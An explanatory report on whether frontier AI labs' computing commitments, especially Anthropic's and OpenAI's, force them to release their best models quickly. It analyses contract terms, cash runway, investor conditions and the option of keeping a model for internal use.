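# Do AI labs' computing bills force them to release their best models?

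## What is the argument that spending forces labs to release their best models?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems. People in the field call these companies labs. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of ability that any developer has reached. Training and running such models takes vast numbers of specialized chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing over the coming years, far more than either has earned so far. A common view is that promises this large force a lab to start selling its best model soon.

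Whether that view is right affects more than the labs' finances. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" and make the risks of AI more acute. If computing bills determine when labs release their models, a lab that wants another three months of testing must first find the money for it. If they do not, a lab could keep a model much stronger than any available to the public and use it for its own projects for as long as it liked.

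### How a lab spends and earns money

Computing is a lab's largest expense. Some of it is research compute, used for experiments and for training future models. The rest is mostly inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, including the many who pay nothing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about four times as much on research compute as on serving customers, according to figures from its share sale prospectus reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that, leaving research aside, OpenAI spent more than twice as much on inference in late 2025 as on staff, marketing and offices combined.

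Labs mostly rent their computers. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google own the data centers and chips, so they bear the capital expenditure (money spent on long-lived assets), and the labs owe them payment each year. This is starting to change. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centers.

Labs earn revenue from individuals who pay monthly subscriptions for chatbots such as ChatGPT. Software developers pay by the token, a fragment of text, to use a model through an API, an interface that lets their own programs call it. Businesses sign contracts, many of which also charge by use. OpenAI has started showing ads to some ChatGPT users. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by use, and Kahn reported that many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little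 or no notice.

This income is often described using two measures, gross margin and run-rate revenue. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for a lab is mostly inference. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. When Anthropic quoted a run rate of $65 billion, it was taking in about $5.4 billion a month and had not earned $65 billion over a year, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Because a lab's customers can leave at short notice, its actual revenue over a year could differ greatly from its run rate.

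Amodei combined these points in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, using numbers that he stressed were stylized. In his example, a lab pays $100 billion a year for computing and uses half of it for inference. That half supports $150 billion of revenue, a gross margin of two-thirds, and the lab keeps $50 billion after paying for the research half. But it has to commit to the $100 billion a year or two ahead, because data centers take that long to build or reserve. How the lab then splits the chips depends on demand. If customers buy less than it expected, the lab uses the spare capacity for research and the next model is stronger, but the bill stays at $100 billion. On these figures, which leave out staff, a lab can lose a third of its expected sales before it makes a loss.

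### What a lab can do with a finished model

A lab can release a model to almost anyone who pays, or give limited access to chosen partners, such as a few companies or a government agency. It can also keep the model for internal use only.

Internal deployment is a lab's use of a model for its own work, such as writing code or doing AI research. It can happen in all of these cases, since a lab that sells a model usually uses it too. The cases differ in who else can use the model. The withheld frontier is a lab's best model during the time, which may be short, when only the lab, or the lab and a few partners, can use it. The essay *Model access for third parties* separates "non-release", where outsiders in general never get the best models, from "deployment lag", where they get them late. Most of the financial argument concerns lag. Limited access is an awkward middle case, because partners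 can pay, sometimes a good deal, for a model that the public cannot buy.

### The argument in five links

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, gave a short version of the argument in June 2026, when the US government was restricting access to new models. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reprinted, Ball wrote that labs recoup a significant fraction of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. On this account, every week of delay leaves a lab less time to sell the model at high margins.

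Strictly speaking, the cost of training cannot hurry anyone once the model exists. The lab has spent that money whether it releases or not. What can hurry a lab is the income it stands to lose and the bills it has still to pay, so a fuller version of the argument begins with those bills:

1. A lab fixes its payments for computing in advance, and owes much of the money whether or not customers turn up.
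2. Investors will not cover those payments for ever.
3. Revenue therefore has to cover the rest.
4. Revenue depends on selling the best model.
5. Delay is therefore expensive, and labs release quickly.

Each of these could turn out to be false, or true of one lab and false of another.

Amodei told Patel that if a lab bought $1 trillion a year of computing and then earned only $800 billion, nothing could stop it from going bankrupt. He said this is why Anthropic buys less computing than its most optimistic forecasts would justify. This risk would mostly disappear if the contracts let a lab cancel, postpone or pass on unneeded capacity at little cost. Some contracts may allow this, but Kahn reported that Anthropic owes much of its committed spending however much computing it uses.

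Labs' savings fall far short of their computing bills. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The payments are spread over years, so the question is how long investors will keep providing cash. The essay *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* guessed that labs could stay unprofitable for about one more round of fundraising. A reader replied that the money could keep coming if labs went public, because so many people want to own AI shares. But Axios, in *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026), expected public shareholders to demand growing earnings and wider margins.

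This part of the argument would fail if investors were willing to fund progress without sales. Sevilla and colleagues pointed out that even a loss-making model helps a lab raise money, because it demonstrates progress. They were referring to released models, and a private demonstration might or might not work as well. The argument would also fail for a lab with a rich parent company. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google can pay for frontier research out of its other businesses.

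If investors pay only part of the bill, a lab will almost certainly need revenue to cover the rest. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that, to meet its commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." Amodei told Patel that the whole industry is in the same position, because a lab that put all its computing into training and served no customers could not raise money or sign the next year's computing deals. A lab could reduce its need to sell AI by doing less research, which would shrink the bill, or by earning money another way, such as using its own model to trade on financial markets.

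The argument rests mostly on the claim that revenue depends on the best model, and that claim is easier to doubt. The case for it starts from how little it costs a customer to switch. According to *Unit economics vs the singularity*, if a lab stopped training better models, competitors would catch up, undercut it and take its customers. Distillation, which means training a smaller, cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps them catch up faster. US officials have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. If the officials are right, those developers built comparable systems at lower cost and then released subsidized versions in Western markets, as Axios explained in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

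Patel concluded that, in general, a lab's margin "is limited by how good the alternative is". Amodei disagreed with the most pessimistic reading of this. He expects three or perhaps four firms to survive, as in cloud computing, and their models to have different enough strengths that each firm keeps some margin even without a runaway lead.

To keep its customers, a lab only needs to sell a model as good as its rivals' models, which may not be the best one it has. A lab with a clear lead could sell its second-best model and still match everyone else, so the argument applies most strongly to labs that are level with their rivals or behind them.

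Some customers may also not want the best model, whatever its price. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath Palihapitiya flags a payback problem for frontier AI labs* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the investor drew attention to a chart in which Fable, Anthropic's most capable model, accounted for only 11% of the company's revenue. The figure comes third-hand from social media. Even if correct, it could understate Fable's value, since a customer may choose a lab for its best model and then send most of the routine work to a cheaper model.

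Even if revenue does depend on the best model, delay is expensive only if it destroys income instead of postponing it. Suppose a model will earn well for six months. If those months begin on the day of release, a lab that waits four weeks gets the same money four weeks later, which costs it little unless it is short of cash. If they end on a fixed date, because a rival's model is due then, the lab loses four weeks of income. Ball's argument assumes something like the fixed date. Falling prices also suggest that delay destroys income. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped faster than the cost of electricity ever did, and it keeps dropping whether or not any one lab releases its model. Investors may also value labs lower if the government holds up their most valuable products, as Axios suggested in *AI access fight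 divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

A shortage of chips would weaken this last step. If a lab is already using all its chips to serve older models, it has to move some of them off models that customers are paying for to launch a new one. The launch then adds only the difference between what the new model earns and what the old one would have earned on the same chips.

### When is a lab forced?

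A lab can choose an expensive delay as long as it can pay its bills. Let B be the bills that fall due during the delay, R the revenue in that time from models already on sale, and F the cash the lab holds plus whatever it can raise. If R + F is smaller than B, the lab has to release the model, cut its costs or default. If R + F is larger, waiting reduces the lab's profit, but its managers can decide to accept that. Waiting gets harder over time because older models earn less as rivals overtake them, and the lab can raise less if investors lose patience. A lab that can afford to wait one month may therefore be unable to wait twelve.

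In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue, or a substantial part of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission. This is a chief executive's account of his own company. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he had admitted earlier that year that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with profits.

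### Two rival views

People who doubt the argument mostly accept that the bills are real but dispute that labs must release their best models to pay them. One view is that a lab could pay for its computing with revenue from weaker products, including subscriptions, advertising and cheap models for routine work. It would keep its strongest model for research and sell it only when rivals came close to matching it. This works if enough customers care more about price and habit than about having the most capable model.

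The opposing view is that financial pressure may favor keeping the best model private. Selling a model lets competitors build on it and distill it, so a lab with a narrow lead might earn more by using the model to make products that nobody else can. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* made this argument in July 2026, but conceded that the strategy would probably wipe out the lab's revenue from metered access and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had disavowed the idea that week.

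## How much computing have the labs promised to pay for, and can they get out of it?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each signed contracts for about $700 billion of computing. In mid-November 2026, AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) put OpenAI at $730.4 billion and Anthropic at $671.5 billion, with Microsoft third at $70.9 billion. The tracker behind these figures counts each contract at face value, even where that is only a maximum, so the totals are higher than what the labs must pay. The difference can be estimated roughly for Anthropic, because the company had to describe its contracts in a filing for prospective shareholders. OpenAI has published no such filing.

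### Why estimates of Anthropic's total differ

Anthropic published its S-1, the registration statement a US company files before first selling shares to the public, on October 26, 2026. People who read it that week reached very different totals for the computing it had promised to pay for. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion with deals to lease chips. Forlini's total was between $542 billion and $567 billion, and Mowshowitz's was roughly $800 billion.

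Much of the gap comes from leases. A lab that signs a lease rents particular chips or buildings for a fixed term, rather than buying a cloud service, and the lease stays off its balance sheet until the term begins. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) found that by the end of June Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Adding these to Kahn's $475 billion of purchases gives $796 billion, which is probably close to what Mowshowitz counted. Kahn's upper figure seems to include fewer leases.

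Counting a deal for capacity on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, adds an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion. The capacity is due to arrive between 2028 and 2031. Forlini included the deal. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the estimate in its S-1 but left it out of its table of commitments. The totals in that table were still blank in October.

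Anthropic filled them in soon afterwards, giving $895.4 billion in an amendment on November 2 and $900.9 billion in another on November 10. AIStockWire explained that, unlike its own total, this one includes commitments signed after September 30 and an estimated $451.2 billion, about half the total, in payments on leases that had not started by then.

### The main contracts

The table below lists the largest deals. Most of the Anthropic figures come from the November 2 amendment, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The Broadcom figure comes from an older draft prospectus, which Reuters saw in September and *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (KSL, 2026) describes. The conditions on the AMD and Lambda deals come from *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

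| Buyer and supplier | Amount and period | Type of contract | Way out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Cloud service with a minimum spend | Only a serious breach that Google fails to fix | Sean, Zinner |
| Anthropic, Google and others | Estimated $125–150 billion, delivered 2028 to 2031 | Further TPU capacity | Amount varies with delivery, price and deployment conditions | Zinner |
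| Anthropic, Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Cloud service with a minimum spend | Only a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix | Sean |
| Anthropic, Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 | Cloud service with a minimum spend | Breach by Microsoft, or any block of capacity it does not deliver | Sean |
| Anthropic, SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Monthly payments for Nvidia chips | Either side, on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 | Zinner |
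| Anthropic, Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Chip leases | Only default | KSL |
| Anthropic, AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | Chip capacity | Subject to pricing, financing and other terms | KSL, Cape Fear Advisors |
| Anthropic, Lambda | Includes $34.9 billion that is conditional | Computing capacity | That part ends if Lambda cannot secure its building lease | Cape Fear Advisors |
| OpenAI, Oracle | About $300 billion | Capacity for the Stargate data center project | No public terms | AIStockWire |
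| OpenAI, Microsoft | $250 billion | Azure cloud purchases | No public terms | AIStockWire |
| OpenAI, Amazon | About $138 billion | Computing capacity | No public terms | AIStockWire |
| OpenAI, CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42.4 billion | Computing capacity | OpenAI can cancel part | AIStockWire |

Anthropic also has many smaller suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, found that the cloud company Akamai had disclosed a commitment from Anthropic of about $11.6 billion. Anthropic's prospectus does not name Akamai.

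The commitments are growing. In the draft Reuters saw, the Microsoft minimum was $31.4 billion and the SpaceX ceiling was $84.5 billion. For now, Anthropic is more worried about having too little computing than about being stuck with too much.

### How the contracts bind

The strictest terms are in the deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which together come to $276.2 billion. Anthropic has to spend the minimum whether or not it uses the capacity, and weak demand doesn't entitle it to end the deals. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays them the difference.

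Sean pointed out that the cloud companies collect even these payments only as they build, power and hand over each block of capacity. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chips it rents from other firms were arriving later than planned. A late data center postpones Anthropic's bill, but Anthropic does not choose when this happens and has to do without the chips in the meantime.

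The chip leases are about as rigid, and they involve more parties. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Other companies buy the chips, often with borrowed money, and lenders accept the risk because Anthropic has promised to pay rent. Some lenders also want a guarantee from a supplier. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The company has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. The guarantee protects the lenders if the rent stops, but Anthropic would still owe it. Anyone trying to renegotiate such a lease would probably have to satisfy the lenders and the guarantor too.

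Suppliers also offer Anthropic credit, which makes its computing bills easier to pay. Forlini listed up to $42 billion from Broadcom, specifically for Anthropic's rent, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. But Zinner reported that access to Google's money depends partly on Anthropic meeting targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months, and that Google can defer the funding tied to those targets. If Anthropic held back a model for long enough to miss a target, Google could defer that funding just as Anthropic's income fell. Anthropic says it has exceeded the targets in the past.

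Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is much easier to leave. In May 2026 the deal was for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Later agreements raised this to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects to happen in December. The deal consists of two agreements. Either company can give 90 days' notice on the first from January 2027 and on the second from March 2027, so Anthropic could be out of the first by early April and the second by the end of May.

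The $120.5 billion is therefore a ceiling, and only a small part of it is a firm obligation. Kahn's "at least $389.9 billion" for Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft is too high because it is the sum of the whole SpaceX ceiling and the other three companies' minimums as of October.

SpaceX could also end the deal and take its chips back with the same notice. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop SpaceX before its other suppliers, because SpaceX's capacity is expensive and Anthropic says it plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity. But the cheaper capacity arrives later, and some of it depends on other companies raising money.

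### What is owed and what is optional

Of the $895.4 billion in the November 2 amendment, Anthropic said about $213.8 billion could be terminated or depended on conditions not yet met, such as a supplier securing financing, buildings or regulatory approval. That leaves about $680 billion, or 76%, as firm commitments. The proportion was similar in the earlier draft, in which about 80% of $518 billion was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, according to KSL.

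The firm part of the commitment may be slightly larger in practice, because many of the conditions are for the supplier to meet and do not give Anthropic a choice. If Lambda secures its building lease, for example, Anthropic cannot use that condition to back out. Nearly all of the conditional money falls due after September 2027, so canceling those commitments would do little to help a lab that was short of cash over the next few months.

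Nobody outside OpenAI and its suppliers can tell how much of its computing commitments it could cancel. AIStockWire found no public cancellation terms for $688 billion of its $730.4 billion in contracts. OpenAI may be as tightly bound as Anthropic, or it may have negotiated undisclosed exit terms.

### How OpenAI's total changed

OpenAI's figures are even harder to interpret than Anthropic's. In November 2025 Altman put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. By July that target had risen to $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). A presentation that OpenAI prepared the same month for a computing deal gave a figure of about $856 billion for computing and infrastructure between 2026 and 2030,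 according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

OpenAI's $1.4 trillion figure covered eight years and dates from a time when some of its biggest deals were only letters of intent. The later figures are spending plans that end in 2030. The differences between these figures therefore don't show that OpenAI canceled $800 billion of contracts in the winter and signed another $250 billion by the summer.

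Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion over eight years is $175 billion a year, February's target is about $120 billion a year, and $856 billion over five years is $171 billion a year. By this rough measure, OpenAI slowed its plans in February and had almost returned to the original pace by July. Some of the increase may reflect a difference in what was counted, as Stan noted, because the February figure covered only computing.

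The clearest cuts were to the support OpenAI expected from the chipmaker Nvidia. *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest $100 billion became a $30 billion stake. In August, Nvidia also reduced its financial guarantee for an Ohio data center campus that OpenAI plans to use, from up to $250 billion to less than $120 billion, according to *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026). The new guarantee covers a first phase with 4.25 gigawatts of electrical capacity, out of a planned 8, according to *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026). The rest of the campus is still planned, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

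This shows that a large part of any announced total is a statement of intent, which a lab can shrink or delay long before a payment is due. Anyone who treated the $1.4 trillion as debt would have greatly overestimated the pressure on OpenAI to sell. None of the evidence here shows that OpenAI has backed out of a binding contract.

### How much falls due each year

Anthropic expects $70.7 billion of its commitments to fall due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Almost all of the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. After the first year, the bills average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030 and about $30 billion a year from 2031, although Anthropic will presumably have committed to much more by 2031.

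Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is about $68 billion a year. If sales stopped growing now, the first year's commitments would slightly exceed Anthropic's revenue, before it paid any staff. The average annual bill over the following three years would be about 1.7 times its revenue.

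The first-year figure probably assumes that Anthropic stops using SpaceX's capacity before the year ends. Cape Fear Advisors attributed about $45.8 billion of the earlier $69.8 billion estimate to long-term contracts and $4.3 billion to conditional ones. That leaves about $20 billion for SpaceX, enough for only six or seven months at the full rate. If Anthropic kept that capacity all year, its total bill would be nearer $85 billion.

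These payments are large, but Anthropic does not need an extraordinary year to meet them. Its cash exceeds the first year's bill, and its revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters. Growth is slowing, though, as quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, after rising by $6.8 billion in the second.

EconoTimes reported that Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic bases its computing commitments on a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it considers possible. If it still does, it should easily be able to afford a delay of a month or two. But AIStockWire traced $245 billion of contracts that Anthropic signed or amended after June 2026 alone, and whether it could still afford these in a bad year depends on forecasts it has not published.

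OpenAI's plan is much larger relative to its sales. It averages $171 billion a year, nearly five times the roughly $36 billion of revenue that OpenAI expects in 2026. The early years will cost less than the average, and Stan noted that partners are financing much of the construction. But the plan depends on revenue growing almost tenfold in four years, to the $350 billion OpenAI expects in 2030, whereas Anthropic could nearly cover its next year of commitments at its current rate of sales.

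### Suppliers on long contracts, customers on short ones

Some of Anthropic's promises to its suppliers run for twenty years, but its customers have promised it very little. Kahn reported that at the end of June 2026 they had contracted for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver. That was less than Anthropic's revenue in the quarter that had just ended, and a little over 1% of its total commitments.

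Anthropic acknowledged in its S-1 that it expected growth to slow and fluctuate, and that it might have to cut its prices. To reduce the mismatch, it has been moving business customers onto multi-year, non-cancellable contracts with a minimum spend. In exchange, they pay less per token. Google and Amazon sell computing to Anthropic on similar terms.

Contracts of this kind also make revenue depend less on release dates. A customer with a three-year minimum has to pay it even if Anthropic keeps its newest model private for a few months. But a customer who felt shortchanged could cut its use to the minimum and leave when the contract ended. Such contracts totaled $10.8 billion in June, far too little to cover even the next year of computing bills.

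So far, customers' freedom to change what they spend has helped Anthropic enormously. Rijo reported that its net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Most of them had never committed to that increase. But they could also cut their spending without breaking a contract, and the minimum payments Anthropic owes its suppliers would not fall with it.

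### Labs that own their data centers

Google, Meta and SpaceX own many of the data centers they use, though Meta has also signed $65.2 billion of contracts for outside computing. Owners have already paid for the buildings and chips, or borrowed to do so, and those that borrowed are still under pressure to repay their lenders. But if a new model is late, an owner can use the machines for other work or rent them out.

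SpaceX already trains its own Grok models at one of the same sites where it rents capacity to Anthropic, according to a filing quoted by Willison (2026). One customer, which SpaceX did not name, brought in $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 34.5% of its revenue. Cape Fear Advisors noted a Bloomberg report that this customer is Anthropic. SpaceX could keep its next Grok model private and still earn billions of dollars a quarter from its chips, for as long as Anthropic kept renting them. Meta may also rent capacity to Anthropic. The two companies have held preliminary talks, according to Forkast.

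### Using or reselling spare capacity

A lab that rents its chips has fewer choices, but it can use spare ones for research, as in Amodei's example, without finding a buyer or asking a supplier. This brings in no money, but it makes delaying a release less wasteful for a lab that can pay its bills.

Labs could bring in money by reselling computing capacity. Altman wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI was looking at ways to sell computing capacity to other companies. AIStockWire noted that companies that lease data centers often resell the capacity as cloud computing. The leases that make up half of Anthropic's total may therefore be easier to pass on than its cloud purchases, though a landlord or lender might still have to agree.

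A lab with spare long-term computing capacity could probably have sold it at a profit in the third quarter. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing that quarter, and told investors that it cost significantly more than similar capacity under its long-term contracts.

If demand for AI fell everywhere, every lab would have spare chips and few would want to buy them, so resale is poor protection against the crash that worries investors most. Resale works much better for a lab that loses sales because it held back a model. Its customers would go to rivals, who would need more chips to serve them. The lab could cover part of its bill by renting its chips to those rivals, if it was willing to help them grow.

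## Do investors require releases, or only signs of progress?

Late in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had about $130 billion in hand, nearly all of it from investors. Neither needs next month's sales to pay next month's bills. Whether computing bills force a release therefore depends on how long the cash would last if sales disappointed, and on what a lab has to show investors to get more.

### How long the cash would last

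A company's runway is how long its cash will last at a given rate of spending. The labs' reported losses are a poor guide to it, because they include large items that use no cash. Mowshowitz traced a loss of about $80 billion in Anthropic's accounts to notes that convert into stock, which the company had to revalue because its shares had risen in value. OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was $60.4 billion, but its operating loss was $20.9 billion. Cape Fear Advisors attributed the difference to similar revaluations.

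Anthropic has spent little of its investors' money. It had raised $141 billion before its stock-market listing and still had $131 billion of it. Its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026, at $3.9 billion, but it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Even if it lost that much cash every quarter, $131 billion would last more than fifty years. The listing on November 19 raised about $81 billion more, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic may have received somewhat less, because its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) said that existing shareholders would sell some of the shares and keep the proceeds.

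OpenAI is using up its cash much faster. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reported that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to a person familiar with its finances, and expected to burn $45 billion in 2026. At that rate, the cash would last 2.9 years. An unused bank credit line of about $4.7 billion, which OpenAI (2026) announced in March, would add five or six weeks. But the rate may not hold. According to R&D World, OpenAI's earlier internal projections put losses at $14 billion in 2026 and a total of $115 billion through 2029. Losses and cash burn are different measures, but $45 billion is more than three times the loss projected for 2026.

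Both labs' computing bills are about to grow. The table shows how long each lab's cash would last if they do, first with revenue unchanged and then with revenue halved.

| | Anthropic before listing | Anthropic with $81 billion more | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $131 billion | $212 billion | $130 billion |
| Runway at 2026 cash use | No limit in sight | No limit in sight | 2.9 years |
| With coming computing bills, revenue flat | 3.6 years | Beyond 2030 | 1.1 to 1.9 years |
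| With coming computing bills, revenue halved | 2.1 years | 3.1 years | 0.9 to 1.4 years |

These estimates compare Anthropic's signed commitments with revenue of $68 billion a year. They compare two versions of OpenAI's spending plan, February's $120 billion a year and July's $171 billion, with a run rate of $50 billion.

The estimates leave out staff, other running costs and any new computing contracts. If revenue stayed flat, Anthropic would have about $11 billion a year for all of these until the end of 2030, including the money from its listing. That is probably not enough for a company growing this fast. The comparison also makes Anthropic look stronger than it should, because its figures cover only signed contracts while OpenAI's cover everything it hopes to buy. OpenAI's first bills should be below the average, and it could shrink its plan again.

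Still, a short delay would not come close to bankrupting either lab. If OpenAI sold nothing for three months, it would lose about $12.5 billion, a tenth of its cash. Anthropic would lose about $17 billion. Holding back one new model while the old ones stayed on sale would cost far less. A delay of a year or more would be riskier for OpenAI, because it would probably need to raise money during that year.

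### What the funding terms require

The public terms of each lab's funding do not require it to release a model. Some of the money depends on revenue, some on a stock-market listing, and some on milestones that the companies have kept secret.

Amazon's investment in OpenAI is the best documented. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, starting with $15 billion. GeekWire found in the filings that Amazon could invest the other $35 billion whenever it liked, but would have to do so if OpenAI filed to go public or if a milestone that the companies blacked out was reached. After the milestone, Amazon would have five business days to buy all its remaining shares. The obligation would lapse if neither event happened by the end of 2028, or if a separate partnership agreement between the companies ended.

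Two days before the deal, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that the milestone under discussion was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. If so, the milestone would depend on what OpenAI had built, not what it had put on sale, and Amazon could check it in private. Nobody outside the two companies knows whether the final agreement uses this milestone.

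Amazon paid early, investing $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion soon afterwards, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not say why it had paid. Meeting the secret milestone would have required Amazon to pay all the money within days, so the two payments look more like Amazon's own choice, unless the milestone was met in the last days of June.

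Anthropic's backers set conditions more closely tied to sales. Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that Google invested $10 billion in April and promised $30 billion more if Anthropic met performance targets. ITPro's *Google once again ramps up funding for Anthropic* noted that Anthropic had not explained the targets, but Anthropic's later filing showed that some of Google's funding depends on revenue over the previous twelve months. Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic and offered up to $20 billion more, tied to "certain commercial milestones."

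A revenue target puts some pressure on a lab to release a new model, but doesn't require it to. Anthropic could meet a target by selling more of its older models, if customers kept buying them. If customers left for a rival's better model, though, Anthropic would almost have to release a better one of its own in time to meet the target.

Amazon's credit line for Anthropic has a different kind of condition, which depends on Amazon's progress. Cape Fear Advisors found that more of the credit becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. It expires thirty months after Anthropic's listing, which would be in May 2029.

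Many of these investors are also suppliers, which affects what they want. The cloud companies are "essentially financing their customer," the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes told Lauricella in *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. A supplier gets paid for its chips whether the lab uses them to serve customers or to run a secret model for its own research. But Amazon also sells access to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through its cloud and distributes some of OpenAI's products, so it would lose business if the best models stayed private.

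### What a listing changes

Before a lab goes public, investors judge it largely by its revenue run rate and by leaked comparisons with its rivals. In April 2026, The Week's *Is ChatGPT's AI crown slipping?* relayed a report that some of OpenAI's backers were uneasy about its shifting strategy. Anthropic's run rate had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months, mostly because of its coding tools.

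By December OpenAI was having trouble closing a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering both the amount and the valuation it was asking for. Forlini suggested that slowing revenue could be one reason. OpenAI was about 20% short of its revenue targets, partly because customers had not taken to GPT-6.2, its newest model. Releasing the model had done little to reassure investors, who seem to have wanted evidence that customers preferred it. Failing to close the round would be a warning about how much OpenAI can raise later rather than a crisis, since the money would cover only about five months of its current cash burn.

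A listing brings in a large sum at once, and shareholders can't ask for it back. If they dislike a decision, they can sell their shares to someone else, which lowers the share price but doesn't reduce the company's cash. After its listing, Anthropic can more easily pay its bills while delaying a release than it could before.

However, Anthropic must now publish quarterly results, and a missed launch could show up in them within weeks. Investors also follow the quality of its models directly. When Anthropic's disappointing third-quarter growth became known, prediction markets' estimate of its value fell by only about 4%. Mowshowitz thought the drop was so small because people already knew that its models had slipped against the competition. A long fall in the share price would make it more expensive to raise money by selling new shares, and make shares less useful for paying staff.

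Rolfes listed what public investors would want from Anthropic: lasting revenue, customers who stay, and a gross margin of 70%, up from the 44% he estimated. He also told them to watch whether stronger safeguards "could ever slow product releases" or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models. He treated delay as a business risk that a company should disclose, rather than a reason to refuse it money. He thought Anthropic needed better products and closer ties with customers, not just a better model.

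OpenAI plans to list in 2027, so it has the most reason to show strong sales over the coming months. But it may not be ready. According to a Forbes report that index.vn reposted, OpenAI's finance chief had warned that the company might not meet public-company reporting standards if it listed in 2026. Until it lists, it depends on private investors, who can wait for better numbers before they commit.

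### Safe Superintelligence

Investors do not always insist on a public product, since they have funded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) without one. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded SSI with two colleagues in June 2024 to build a safe superintelligence and nothing else. He called the approach "scale in peace." According to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, SSI published no research for two years, and its website had little more than a mission statement and a way to apply for jobs.

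Investors have funded SSI without a product to sell. It raised $1 billion in September 2024, when it had about ten employees, and $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. In July 2026 Nvidia made what SSI called a "substantial" investment. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that SSI had no product, no revenue and no plans to sell anything soon. The company said it would use the money to increase its computing tenfold within a year because its research was now "worth scaling."

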